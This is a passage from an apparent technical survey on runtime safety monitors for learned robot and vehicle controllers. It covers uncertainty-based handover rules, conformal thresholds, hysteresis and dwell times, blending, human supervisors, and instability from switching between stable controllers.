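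where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a curve is. If every network predicts the same wide curve, as on the damp road, *u* is zero. If each predicts a narrow curve in a different place, *u* is large, up to ln *K* for *K* networks. The monitor has to run all *K* networks in every cycle.

Dropout sampling needs only one network. The monitor runs it several times on the same input, switching off a random part of it each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

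**Evidential networks.** An *evidential* network estimates the uncertainty in a single run. *SEVI*, the method by Shithil and Liu whose risk thresholds came up earlier, uses a critic of this type. Its network outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, ν, α and β. The lack-of-data uncertainty is

β / (ν(α − 1)).

Here β/(α − 1) is the estimated noise, and ν acts like a count of the observations behind the estimate. With a noise of 1, the uncertainty is 1 if ν is 1 and 0.02 if ν is 50. The uncertainty is not fully separated from the noise, since doubling the noise also doubles the uncertainty. Training penalises high evidence when the prediction is wrong, but only on recorded data, so nothing forces ν to be small in states far from that data.

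**Distance from the training data.** A monitor can also measure how far the current state is from the recorded ones, or use a second network trained to estimate how likely the state is under the training data. The state alone is a poor guide with a world model, because the model turns unfamiliar scenes into familiar-looking ones. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues' monitor detected 56% of unsafe states using the likelihood of the state, 87% using the likelihood of the state and action together, and 95% using ensemble disagreement.

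Shithil and Liu measured the time per decision for three of these methods and for an ordinary critic, all on a workstation with a powerful graphics card:

| Method | Work in each cycle | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, no uncertainty | one run | 1.0 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Evidential critic | one run | 1.0 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Dropout sampling | several runs of one network | 3.0 ms | 4.2 ms |
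| Ensemble | one run of each network | 7.0 ms | 8.2 ms |

The physical robot made ten decisions per second, so even the ensemble used only 8% of the time available for each decision. The evidential critic's speed would matter more on a small onboard computer or for a robot that has to make hundreds of decisions per second.

### Tracking the model's error

If the designer has a model of the system, the monitor can compare the model's predictions with what the system does. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) builds this comparison into a Simplex design. Its model predicts that the state *x* changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the command and *A* and *B* are known matrices. The real system changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*, where *f* is everything the model leaves out. If the task policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the vehicle accelerates at only 1 m/s², *f*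 is −1 m/s².

Calculating *f* directly would require differentiating a noisy measurement, which amplifies the noise. The monitor instead calculates a smoothed version of *f* with a low-pass filter. Rearranging the equations lets the filter use only the measured state and the command, and its output equals the smoothed *f* exactly, whatever the task policy commands. For a small linear model, this takes a few multiplications per cycle.

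A healthy system also has some model error. The designer specifies a bound on this error for each state, and passing that bound through the same filter gives the largest output a healthy system can produce. The backup takes over when the filter's output exceeds this maximum. It also takes over when the state is about to leave the recoverable set, as in ordinary Simplex.

In 5,000 simulated failures of an aircraft's pitch control, the monitor detected 99.9% within 0.2 seconds. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times per second, because the filter smoothed it away. It also missed a software fault that produced random commands, because the aircraft responded to them as the model predicted. The recoverable-set rule detected the software fault 0.3 seconds after it began.

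A model-error monitor detects a fault only when it affects the motion. Worn brakes cause no error while the vehicle accelerates, so the monitor would detect them only after the backup had started to brake, which may be too late. Wang and colleagues exclude actuator failures from their proof. A designer could test for this fault by having the vehicle brake briefly at the start of each drive.

### SEVI: either risk or uncertainty

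SEVI's monitor hands over if the predicted risk of the proposed action reaches one threshold or its uncertainty reaches another. Feng and colleagues' monitor for the humanoid robot uses the same kind of rule. The recovery policy learns beforehand from recordings of people steering the robot back from near-failures by remote control, 150 for each simulated task and 200 for the physical robot. It selects actions for low predicted risk, regardless of uncertainty. Control returns to the task policy as soon as a proposed action is below both thresholds.

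Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs that the critic had not trained on, and then kept them fixed. The uncertainty thresholds were 0.56, 0.64 and 0.45 for the three tasks. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 8%, 9% and 5% respectively, so performance didn't depend much on the exact settings.

In the two simulated tasks, an arm removed the middle block from a stack or placed a square nut on a peg. In the third task, a physical arm plugged in a USB connector while avoiding parts of a motherboard and excessive force. Each method learned the simulated tasks five times and the USB task three times, for three hours each. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during learning, with the final success rate in brackets. All versions with a recovery policy used the same one.

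| Method | Blocks | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| Ordinary critic, risk threshold | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| Evidential critic, risk threshold only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI: risk or uncertainty threshold | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30.0%, 13.4% and 57.1% compared with the ordinary critic, which represents earlier recovery-based learning. With only the risk threshold, the evidential critic did about as well as the ordinary one, so the improvement comes from the uncertainty test.

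The uncertainty test can't replace the risk test. According to the percentages in the paper, using uncertainty alone led to about 695 unsafe events across the three tasks, compared with 626 for risk alone and 479 for both. This makes sense because a danger that is well represented in the data causes no uncertainty. The combined rule also triggers in every state where the risk rule does and in some others, so part of the gain may come from intervening more often. A comparison at equal intervention rates would settle this. The higher success rates suggest that the extra interventions didn't interfere with the tasks.

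The remaining failures are still frequent, with fifteen unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes on average. In a separate test with unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, the critic flagged only 57% of the failed USB runs, and under changed conditions it flagged 48% of the failed nut runs. The ensemble flagged 43% and 34%, respectively. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI has no formal guarantee, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

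### A threshold from 99 safe runs

*Split conformal prediction* is a way to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. It needs only runs that ended safely and that played no part in training. Suppose the designer has 99 of them and accepts a false alarm in 5% of safe runs:

1. For each run, record the highest uncertainty that occurred. This is the run's score.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
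3. Use the score at position ⌈0.95 × (99 + 1)⌉ = 95 as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

A new safe run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last five, so the probability is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution, provided the runs are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information.

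The score has to cover a whole run because one run contains many checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 70% of runs with 120 checks would contain at least one. Seo and colleagues use a softer version of the score, which allows a small share of the checks in each run to exceed the threshold so that one noisy value doesn't determine the result.

The 5% is an average over possible sets of recorded runs. With 99 runs, the actual rate for one threshold is between about 2% and 9% in nine cases out of ten. With 999 runs, it is between about 4% and 6%. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

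Conformal prediction limits how often a monitor hands over needlessly, but it doesn't limit missed dangers. Even a monitor that compared random numbers with a threshold set this way would raise false alarms in only 5% of safe runs. To estimate how many dangers the monitor misses, the designer needs failed runs, as Shithil and Liu had, and the estimate applies only to the kinds of failure in those runs.

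### Handovers change the states the system visits

The 99 runs were recorded without interventions. Until the first handover, a monitored run is identical to an unmonitored one, so the 5% limit on a first false alarm still holds. After the handover, the backup takes the system to states that the task policy may never reach by itself. For example, the vehicle might stop 30 m from the wall and have to start again from there, which happens in none of the recordings. The limit therefore does not apply to a second alarm. If the task policy keeps learning, as in SEVI, the limit may not apply to the first alarm either.

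Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, address the same problem for controllers that use a conformal limit on a learned model's error. Using the limit changes the controller, which then visits other states, where the limit may be wrong. They raise the limit by a bound on how much changing the controller can shift the errors. This restores the guarantee if the designer can find such a bound, which is easier when the controller changes in small steps.

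Another option is to adjust the threshold during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, do this for a learned value that is positive in safe states. After every step, their monitor checks whether the value of the last action was too optimistic by more than the current safety margin. It then updates an error allowance α*ₜ*:

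α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + λ(α − error*ₜ*),

where error*ₜ* is 1 if the value was too optimistic and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller allowance means a larger margin and earlier handovers. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the allowance by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. The allowance therefore stays level when one step in five is an error.

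This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run average. If the allowance starts at 0.2, the error rate over 600 steps lies between about 17% and 23%, and all the errors could fall in the seconds before a collision. The check also compares the learned value with the value the same network gives one step later, so if the network is consistently wrong at both steps, the check finds no errors and the monitor doesn't adapt. The update treats a slight misjudgement the same as a disastrous one. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that accounts for how serious the errors are.

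Huriot and colleagues tested their rule in a driving simulation with fixed and movable obstacles. In runs of 1,000 steps, the task policy alone spent 287 steps in states that were unsafe according to the learned value. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140 steps, and the adaptive one, at its strictest, to 20. The task policy alone reached 5.9 goals per run, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one. The adaptive rule is better by its own measure of safety, but both monitors cut the number of goals by about 80% or more, and the backup was in control over 40% of the time.

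### Giving an adapting controller time to recover

Some task policies can cope with a fault if they have time to adjust. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a controller that infers from a simulated spacecraft's motion which actuator fault has occurred and compensates for it. It recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's direction and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. The spacecraft can break a limit during the adjustment. If the backup takes over at the first breach and is *latched*, meaning it keeps control until a separate release condition holds, the task policy cannot finish its recovery.

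Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline, set by split conformal prediction in the same way as the uncertainty threshold but with recovery time as the score. For example, a designer could take 99 held-out faults from which the controller recovered and sort them by recovery time. If the 95th shortest time is 40 seconds, the controller gets 40 seconds after a breach, and the backup takes over only if the spacecraft hasn't recovered by then. At most 5% of the faults that the controller can handle would then lead to a needless handover. Shojaei reports that with the deadline, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous and the system still caught the cases in which the controller didn't recover.

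Such a deadline must start from a breach of a limit the system can safely exceed for a while, and it needs a hard limit as well: the backup must take over at once if the state reaches the edge of the recoverable set. A spacecraft far from any obstacle can often wait, but a vehicle 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s has 20 m of margin, which can shrink by up to 28 m per second. It can wait at most 0.7 seconds, and less once delays are counted.

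Unfamiliar faults affect a deadline less than they affect an uncertainty threshold. On faults outside its training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in only 57 to 67% of cases, so the 40-second deadline would no longer match the controller's abilities. But the backup still takes over after 40 seconds if the controller hasn't recovered, whatever the fault.

### Whether the backup would do better

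The main objection to handing over on uncertainty is that the backup may do no better than the task policy in an unfamiliar state. In Shojaei's tests, a conventional controller that didn't know about the actuator faults recovered from none of them. Handing over to such a backup would have guaranteed failure where the task policy would probably have recovered. SEVI's recovery policy has a similar weakness, since it learned from at most 200 recoveries and may be as unreliable as the task policy when the critic is uncertain.

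The task policy may also work well in unfamiliar conditions. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the motion became very unlike the training data, yet the network kept the pole up and the cart within bounds. A monitor that triggers on unfamiliarity would have intervened unnecessarily. The test covered only 20 time steps per run, but it supports their conclusion that a monitor should predict violations directly and widen the prediction to account for uncertainty.

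One approach is to hand over before the system reaches unfamiliar states. Seo and colleagues train their fallback to treat such states as failures, so it learns to steer away from them, and the monitor triggers while the system is still in states the fallback can handle. They tested this on a physical arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. When they replayed 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, the version that accounted for uncertainty had fewer collapses than the version that did not. The method assumes that the system starts in a familiar state and that nothing disturbs it suddenly, as fog appearing within a second would.

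For sudden changes, the backup should not depend on whatever has become unreliable. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the fallback uses only the measurements that remain trustworthy when the perception system fails. It steers towards a *recovery set*, states where the robot can stay safe without full knowledge of its surroundings. For a flying robot, these could be the states where it is on the ground with its motors off. The task controller has to plan normal operation so that the fallback can always reach the recovery set, which reduces performance somewhat even when nothing goes wrong.

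A designer can also prove that the backup tolerates the error that triggers it, as Wang and colleagues do in RSimplex. Their backup keeps the system within a fixed distance of an ideal model as long as the model error stays below a known bound, and they shrink the recoverable set by that distance. The proof doesn't cover errors above the bound.

The most direct approach is to include the uncertainty in the test of whether the backup can still recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with every prediction and widens it where data are scarce. The method predicts the backup's path at run time as usual, but requires the backup to succeed with high probability instead of certainty.

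If the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s and its brakes may deliver anything from 2.5 to 5 m/s², the backup takes over about 80 m from the wall, plus the distance covered during the lead time. The 80 m is the stopping distance under the weakest braking. At 200 m, the backup does not take over, because even the weakest braking would be enough. Each recorded stop on the gravel narrows the range, and the handover point moves to match what the brakes can do. For robots without a model good enough to simulate the backup, separate thresholds on risk and uncertainty are still more practical.

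## When to give control back: chattering, hysteresis and hold times

Suppose the task policy gets control back as soon as the handover condition is false. With the half-second delay budget, the vehicle's backup takes over when the distance to the wall falls to *v*²/10 + 0.7*v* + 0.35, which is 54.35 m at 20 m/s. One decision period later, the backup has slowed the vehicle to 19.5 m/s and the required distance is just below the distance left, so the task policy gets control back. It accelerates for one period, after which the distance left is 2.5 m less than required, and the backup takes over again. If the motor and brakes responded instantly, there would be nine handovers and nine returns in the first 4.5 seconds, and the task policy would never act for more than 0.1 seconds at a time.

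The delay budget covers these excursions, so the vehicle stays safe, but the chattering causes other problems. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interruptions to other components and an unpleasant ride. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes a pacemaker example in which a sudden jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute makes the patient dizzy. Chattering also stops both controllers from finishing their manoeuvres. The vehicle's brakes take about a quarter of a second to reach full force, so a backup that keeps control for only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds never brakes fully.

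### Chattering from noise alone

Noise can cause chattering even when the true state isn't changing. If the true margin lies exactly on the threshold and the noise in each reading is independent, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side. The decision then changes on half of all samples on average, or ten times a second at 20 samples per second.

A separate return threshold makes false returns much rarer. If it lies three standard deviations of the noise from the signal's true value, a single reading crosses it with a probability of 0.135%, so at 20 readings per second the first false return occurs after about 37 seconds on average. At two standard deviations the average is 2.2 seconds, and at four it is 26 minutes. These figures assume independent errors, but the errors in smoothed readings persist from one sample to the next, so designers should measure the flip rate on recorded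 data.

The gap has to cover the vehicle's motion as well as the sensor noise. If the distance reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a gap of three standard deviations is 0.3 m, but the vehicle overshoots its threshold by 2.5 m in one period of acceleration.

### Return rules and when they suit

| Rule | Task policy gets control back | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlatched | As soon as the handover condition is false | Cheap, fast switches between similar controllers | Chatters |
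| Release condition | When the backup has reached a defined end point | Recoveries with a clear end, such as a full stop | The end point may be far beyond what safety needs |
| Two thresholds | When the margin passes a stricter threshold | One margin that is easy to measure | The backup may never reach the stricter threshold |
| Smaller safe set | When the state enters a second set inside the first | Systems with several interacting variables | Needs a second set |
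| Fixed hold time | After a set time | Backups with a known settling time | Too long for easy recoveries |
| Release by a person | After someone has checked the system | Faults that may still be present | The system waits |

All the rules except the unlatched one require the monitor to store which controller is active. Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as latched, with a clear flight path as its release condition.

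*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes an unlatched design called gatekeeper. It searches for the longest time the task policy could continue before the backup has to take over, and lets the task policy act whenever that time is greater than zero. This gives the task policy the most control, but control can return to it even when the certified time is only a few milliseconds.

Having a person return control makes sense when the monitor can't tell whether the cause of the handover is gone. If a loose cable makes a speed sensor fail for two seconds, the readings look normal afterwards, and an automatic rule would return control until the next failure. The backup must be able to keep the system safe until the person responds, which is possible for a parked vehicle but not for an aircraft in flight. One compromise is to return control automatically at first and call a person after, say,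 the third handover in a minute.

### How far apart to set two thresholds

Using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it is called *hysteresis*. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works this way. The gap guarantees a minimum time between switches:

minimum time = gap / fastest rate of change of the signal.

If each reading can be off by up to *e*, subtract 2*e* from the gap first.

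For the vehicle, the signal is the surplus, which is the distance to the wall minus the distance required by the handover rule. Suppose the backup takes over at a surplus of zero and returns control at 7 m. Full braking raises the surplus by 3.5 m per second, so the backup keeps control for 2 seconds. Accelerating when the speed is 20 m/s lowers it by 29.4 m per second, so the same gap guarantees the task policy only 0.24 seconds of control.

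A wide gap can also leave the backup in control indefinitely. In the example, the backup slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 m/s and returns control, and the task policy uses up the surplus within half a second. The backup then brakes to a stop 7 m from the wall. The surplus is now 6.65 m, which is too small for release and can't grow, so the vehicle stays there. A second release condition, such as a standstill, solves this. From a standstill at 7 m, the task policy can accelerate for about 1.7 seconds before the next handover.

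### Returning only inside a smaller set

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), which presents a programming framework for robots, proves that such a deadlock can't occur if the design meets certain conditions. The programmer defines a safe set and a smaller set inside it. The monitor runs once every period Δ. It hands control to the backup if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ, and returns control once the robot is in the smaller set. The look-ahead covers two periods because the backup may start up to one period after the check.

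The main conditions are:

- Every state in the safe set is recoverable.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup eventually brings the robot into the smaller set and keeps it there for at least Δ, so that a check is certain to find it there.
- From the smaller set, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The safety proof doesn't need the second condition, which only ensures that the task policy gets control back. The third condition keeps the task policy in control for at least one period after each return. A period of 0.1 seconds is very short, so the conditions limit chattering but don't prevent it. Desai and colleagues note that a larger inner set gives the task policy more time in control but can cause more switching, and they leave the choice to the programmer.

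Their drone had separate monitors for obstacles and for the battery. For obstacles, the smaller set contained every state from which no command could cause a collision within 2Δ. By this definition, the return condition holds whenever the handover condition doesn't, so there is no gap between the two. The battery monitor made the drone land when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and returned control only when the charge was above 85%. This is sensible, because a drone that took off again with slightly more than the minimum charge would have to land almost immediately.

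In simulation, the drone completed a short course in 10 seconds with the task policy alone, which could collide with obstacles. The course took 14 seconds with the monitor and 24 with the backup alone. Over 104 hours of simulated flight, the task policy was in control more than 96% of the time, and the backup prevented 109 potential failures. In all 34 crashes that did occur, the monitor had triggered a switch but the operating system didn't run the backup in time. Changing the rule for returning control couldn't have prevented these crashes, but Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to do so.

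### A fixed hold time in practice

With a fixed hold time, which control theorists call a *dwell time*, the system doesn't need to measure recovery. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used simulation to choose one for an earlier version of their delivery robot. They started the backup from 11,907 states on each of 100 random paths and recorded how long it took to settle within 0.1 m of the path. The longest time from any starting state in the region they used for switching was 12.45 seconds, so the backup kept control for that long after every handover.

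The hold time kept the driving safe but made it slow. The backup drives at up to 0.5 m/s, so it covers about 6 m in 12.45 seconds, while the sides of the square test track were 7.5 or 10 m long. The fully trained task policy averaged 0.73 m/s on this track but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. With the monitor, the largest deviation fell to 0.708 m and the average speed to 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the backup's 0.490 m/s. On a gently curving track, the monitor barely reduced the speed.

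In their October 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed hold time with a condition on the robot's state. Control returns once the robot enters a small ellipse of states around the path, which is shrunk by a hysteresis ratio to prevent chattering at its edge. Easy recoveries therefore end sooner, and the distance between the ellipse and the edge of the recoverable set acts like the gap between two thresholds. The short interventions in their urban test are consistent with this earlier return, though the robot and both controllers had also changed.

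### What a hold time guarantees: Lu and Mo

*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) mathematically analyses a hold time for a linear system with random noise at every step. The task policy multiplies the state by a gain learned from data, and a bad gain can make the system unstable. The backup uses a gain known to stabilise the system. When the state's distance from the target, its *norm*, reaches a threshold *M*, the backup takes over for *t* steps. The task policy then has control until the norm reaches *M* again.

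Their first example has two state variables and settles without control, so the backup applies no control input. The task policy learns its gain during operation. In the trial they show, the state grows exponentially without switching. With *M* = 10 and *t* = 1, it oscillates around the threshold. With *t* = 30, it settles after one fallback.

One step isn't enough because a single step without control can increase the state's norm by up to 44%, as one variable feeds into the other before both decay. If there were no noise, it would take 13 steps before the norm was certain to be smaller than at the start, whatever the state's direction. After 30 steps, less than 5% of it would remain. The long hold also gives the learning algorithm time to find a better gain. If the gain stayed bad, the state would grow again and trigger another fallback.

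Lu and Mo prove that the long-run average cost, a weighted sum of squared states and commands, stays finite for any task gain. The proof uses an energy function that the backup reduces to at most a fraction ρ of its value at each step, apart from noise. While the task policy is in control, the norm is below *M*, so even a terrible gain can raise the energy only to a fixed level in one step. In both cases,

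expected next energy ≤ ρ × (expected present energy) + *M*²*g*²*p* + *w*,

where *g* is the largest factor by which either controller can enlarge the state in one step, *p* is the largest energy of a state with norm 1, and *w* is the energy added by noise. Repeating this step gives an expected energy of at most

(*M*²*g*²*p* + *w*)/(1 − ρ),

and the cost is at most a constant times this value. The bound doesn't depend on the hold time *t*, so the cost is finite even with *t* = 1. But it is an average and doesn't keep the state within a hard limit. Noise can push the norm above *M* at any time, so the result is weaker than a guarantee that the vehicle never touches the wall.

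The bound also grows with *g*, so a very bad gain can make it enormous. In a follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, Lu and Mo (2022) instead trigger on the difference between the two controllers' commands. The task policy can then never deviate from the backup's command by more than *M*, and the new bound doesn't depend on the task gain.

If the task gain is good, the backup takes over only because of noise, and these handovers are needless. For a large enough threshold and hold time, the extra cost is at most of the order

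*t*^(1/4) × e^(−*cM*²),

where *c* depends on the system. Doubling *M* raises the exponential factor to the fourth power, for example from 0.1 to 0.0001, while doubling *t* increases the bound by only 19%. The hold time has to be long enough that *t* steps of the backup reduce an energy function that the task policy also reduces at every step. A long hold is therefore cheap if handovers are rare, whereas the delivery robot triggered its hold at the sharp corners of its track.

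The bound on the cost of a bad gain also grows with *M*². For a gain that improves with learning, Lu and Mo increase both *M* and *t* with the logarithm of time. They tested this schedule on a simplified model of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant with eight state variables. The cost stayed finite while the early gains were unstable, and the extra cost tended to zero as the gains improved.

These results assume Gaussian noise, in which large disturbances are extremely rare. If the noise has heavier tails but a finite fourth moment, the follow-up paper shows that the extra cost falls only as 1/*M*, so doubling the threshold only halves the bound. Designers therefore shouldn't assume Gaussian noise in a system that sometimes receives large disturbances.

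### Blending the two controllers

Another way to avoid abrupt switches is to mix the commands:

command = (1 − σ) × task policy's command + σ × backup's command,

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of the recoverable set. Ramakrishna and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the weights for a model car that combined a neural network's steering with that of a conventional lane-detection program. The car left the track 60% less often than with the neural network alone and also drove faster. They recommend the method only where occasional violations are tolerable.

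Blending is harder to prove safe because a mixture of two commands may produce behavior that neither controller would produce alone. If the task policy steers left around an obstacle straight ahead and the backup steers right, the average command steers into the obstacle. An equal mixture of accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s² is braking at 1.5 m/s², which takes 133 m to stop the vehicle from 20 m/s, compared with 40 m with the backup alone. Jäger and colleagues also warn of unintended equilibria, where the two commands cancel out and the system gets stuck. Ruling out these effects everywhere may require the backup's influence to start earlier than necessary, which reduces performance.

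A designer can keep the usual guarantee by checking the blended command as if the task policy had proposed it, and handing over fully to the backup controller if the check fails. Blending then makes most transitions smoother, but abrupt handovers can still happen.

Hobbs and colleagues regard the output of safety filters as smooth and free of chatter, whereas Jäger and colleagues count chattering among the filters' main drawbacks. Both views are plausible because the correction grows gradually as the margin shrinks, but small fluctuations near the edge can still turn it on and off.

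The inactive controller can also cause chattering. Many industrial controllers add up past errors to remove a lasting offset. If this sum keeps growing while another controller is in charge, the inactive controller resumes with an extreme command, which may trigger another switch. *Anti-windup* methods prevent this by adjusting the sum to match the command in use. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) reports that, with good anti-windup, industrial switching schemes usually need neither a dead-band (a gap between thresholds) nor a dwell time. Engineers designed the controllers in those schemes to work together, so the result may not hold for an unproven task policy.

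### Handing over to a human supervisor

If the backup is a person, every switch costs that person's time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, express the burden as

burden = *L* × (number of switches) + (number of actions by the person),

where *L* is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each cost 20*L* + 20, and two interventions of ten actions cost 4*L* + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, these come to 120 and 40.

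An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. It uses this prediction both to ask for help and to return control, so interventions often end too early. LazyDAgger still uses the classifier to ask for help, but it returns control only when the difference falls below a stricter threshold. It measures this difference by comparing the robot's proposed action with the supervisor's actual action, which is available during an intervention.

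In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger needed 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. It reduced the total burden in one task however long a switch took, but in the other two only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions and 7.6 actions, respectively. When switching is very fast, many short interventions can be less of a burden.

The team then had a physical robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten trials per method and no further learning:

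| Method | Successes | Switches | Supervisor's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 of 10 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger's rule | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger's rule | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 |

With LazyDAgger, the supervisor performed nine more actions and made 32 fewer switches than with SafeDAgger, so the stricter return rule reduces the supervisor's burden whenever a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. Five of SafeDAgger's failures came from reaching the limit of 15 actions per trial, because short interventions didn't get the robot past the difficult stages. Both of LazyDAgger's failures were missed handovers, in which the robot didn't ask for help although its action was far from the supervisor's. The difference is large, though it comes from only ten trials. The fabric can lie still while the robot waits for help, so the method doesn't solve the lead-time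 problem of a moving vehicle.

### Delay only the return

Any remedy for chattering that works by waiting must delay only the return to the task policy. A late return only reduces performance, but a late handover to the backup controller reduces the safety margin, by more than 8 m for a 0.3-second delay at 20 m/s.

The rules of Lu and Mo, Desai and colleagues, and Jäger and colleagues all keep this asymmetry, because the backup's hold time or stricter threshold never stops the monitor from taking control back from the task policy. Control theorists often impose a dwell time, or an average dwell time, on every controller to prevent growing oscillations. A designer who copies such a rule must not apply the dwell time to the task policy. A dwell time on the backup alone still limits how often control switches, because the task policy can't return until each hold ends.

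The same applies to confirming a signal over several samples. At 20 samples per second, requiring ten consecutive safe readings delays the return by half a second if the vehicle is clearly safe. If the true margin lies on the return threshold, independent noise produces ten in a row only about once every 100 seconds. Requiring ten consecutive alarms before a handover would add almost half a second to the lead time. To widen the gap between the two thresholds, the designer should move the return threshold further into the recoverable set and leave the handover threshold at the value set by the lead time.

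Some backups are safe only for a limited time, so the return to the task policy can't always be delayed indefinitely. A hovering drone runs out of battery, and a car stopped in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The recoverable set then has to account for the backup's time limit, or another backup has to be ready, such as landing the drone or moving the car to the hard shoulder.

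## Instability from switching between two stable controllers

Returning control to the task policy too early can destabilize the system as well as wear out the brakes. Some systems would come to rest under either controller alone but swing further and further out when control alternates between the two. Control theorists originally prescribed dwell times, the minimum time a controller must stay active before the next switch, to prevent this.

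A *switched system* is a family of laws of motion with a rule that selects which one applies. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) lists three problems: which systems are stable however they switch, which are stable under a restricted class of switching, and how to construct switching that stabilises a system. A monitor designer mainly needs answers to the first two.

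### How a switch can add energy

A stable controller steadily lowers its own Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity also used to estimate recoverable sets, but it may raise the other controller's. While the backup runs, the task policy's energy may rise. If the monitor then returns control, the task policy starts with more energy than it had when it lost control. The backup's energy may likewise rise while the task policy runs. If each exchange adds more energy than the controllers remove between switches, the state grows without limit.

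Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* (2013), give an example small enough to follow by hand. The state has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the goal is to bring both to zero. The old, trusted controller is the backup, and a new one is the task policy. The coefficients in each row of this table are the entries of that controller's matrix:

| In control | Rate of change of *x*₁ | Rate of change of *x*₂ | Lyapunov function |
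|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | −0.01*x*₁ + *x*₂ | −*x*₁ − 0.01*x*₂ | *V*₀ = *x*₁² + *x*₂² |
| Task policy | −0.01*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | −0.5*x*₁ − 0.01*x*₂ | *V*₁ = *x*₁² + 4*x*₂² |

The terms with 0.01 add weak damping. Without them, the backup would move the state clockwise around a circle, and the task policy would move it clockwise around an ellipse twice as wide as it is high. Each turn would take 2π (about 6.3) seconds. With the damping, each controller's own function falls by about 2% per second, so both controllers are stable.

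The safety rule requires the backup to be in control whenever the state crosses the positive half of the *x*₁ axis. The monitor checks every π/4 seconds, the time the state takes to make an eighth of a turn. It gives the backup control if the state would cross that half-axis under the task policy before the next check, and returns control to the task policy at the first check where the state would not.

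The next table follows the state from a handover at (1, 0). It leaves out the damping to show what the switches do.

| Moment | State | *V*₀ | *V*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handover | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Return, one period later | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second handover, six periods later | (1.41, 0.35) | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| Return, one period later | (1.25, −0.75) | 2.13 | 3.81 |

The backup keeps *V*₀ constant but moves the state from the long axis of the task policy's ellipse towards the short one, which raises *V*₁. The task policy then follows a larger ellipse back to the long axis. In one turn, the distance from the centre grows from 1 to 1.46, and damping removes only about 5% of it.

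Some turns add less than this. Direct calculation from the matrices shows that the pattern settles into a cycle of three turns and that the distance grows by 42% every 17 seconds, even with damping. In Kloos and Majumdar's simulation, the state stayed within 10 units of zero under either controller alone but swung into the hundreds with immediate returns. The system never broke the safety rule, because the rule limits only which controller is active at the crossing, not how far the state is from zero.

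### How slowly the monitor must switch

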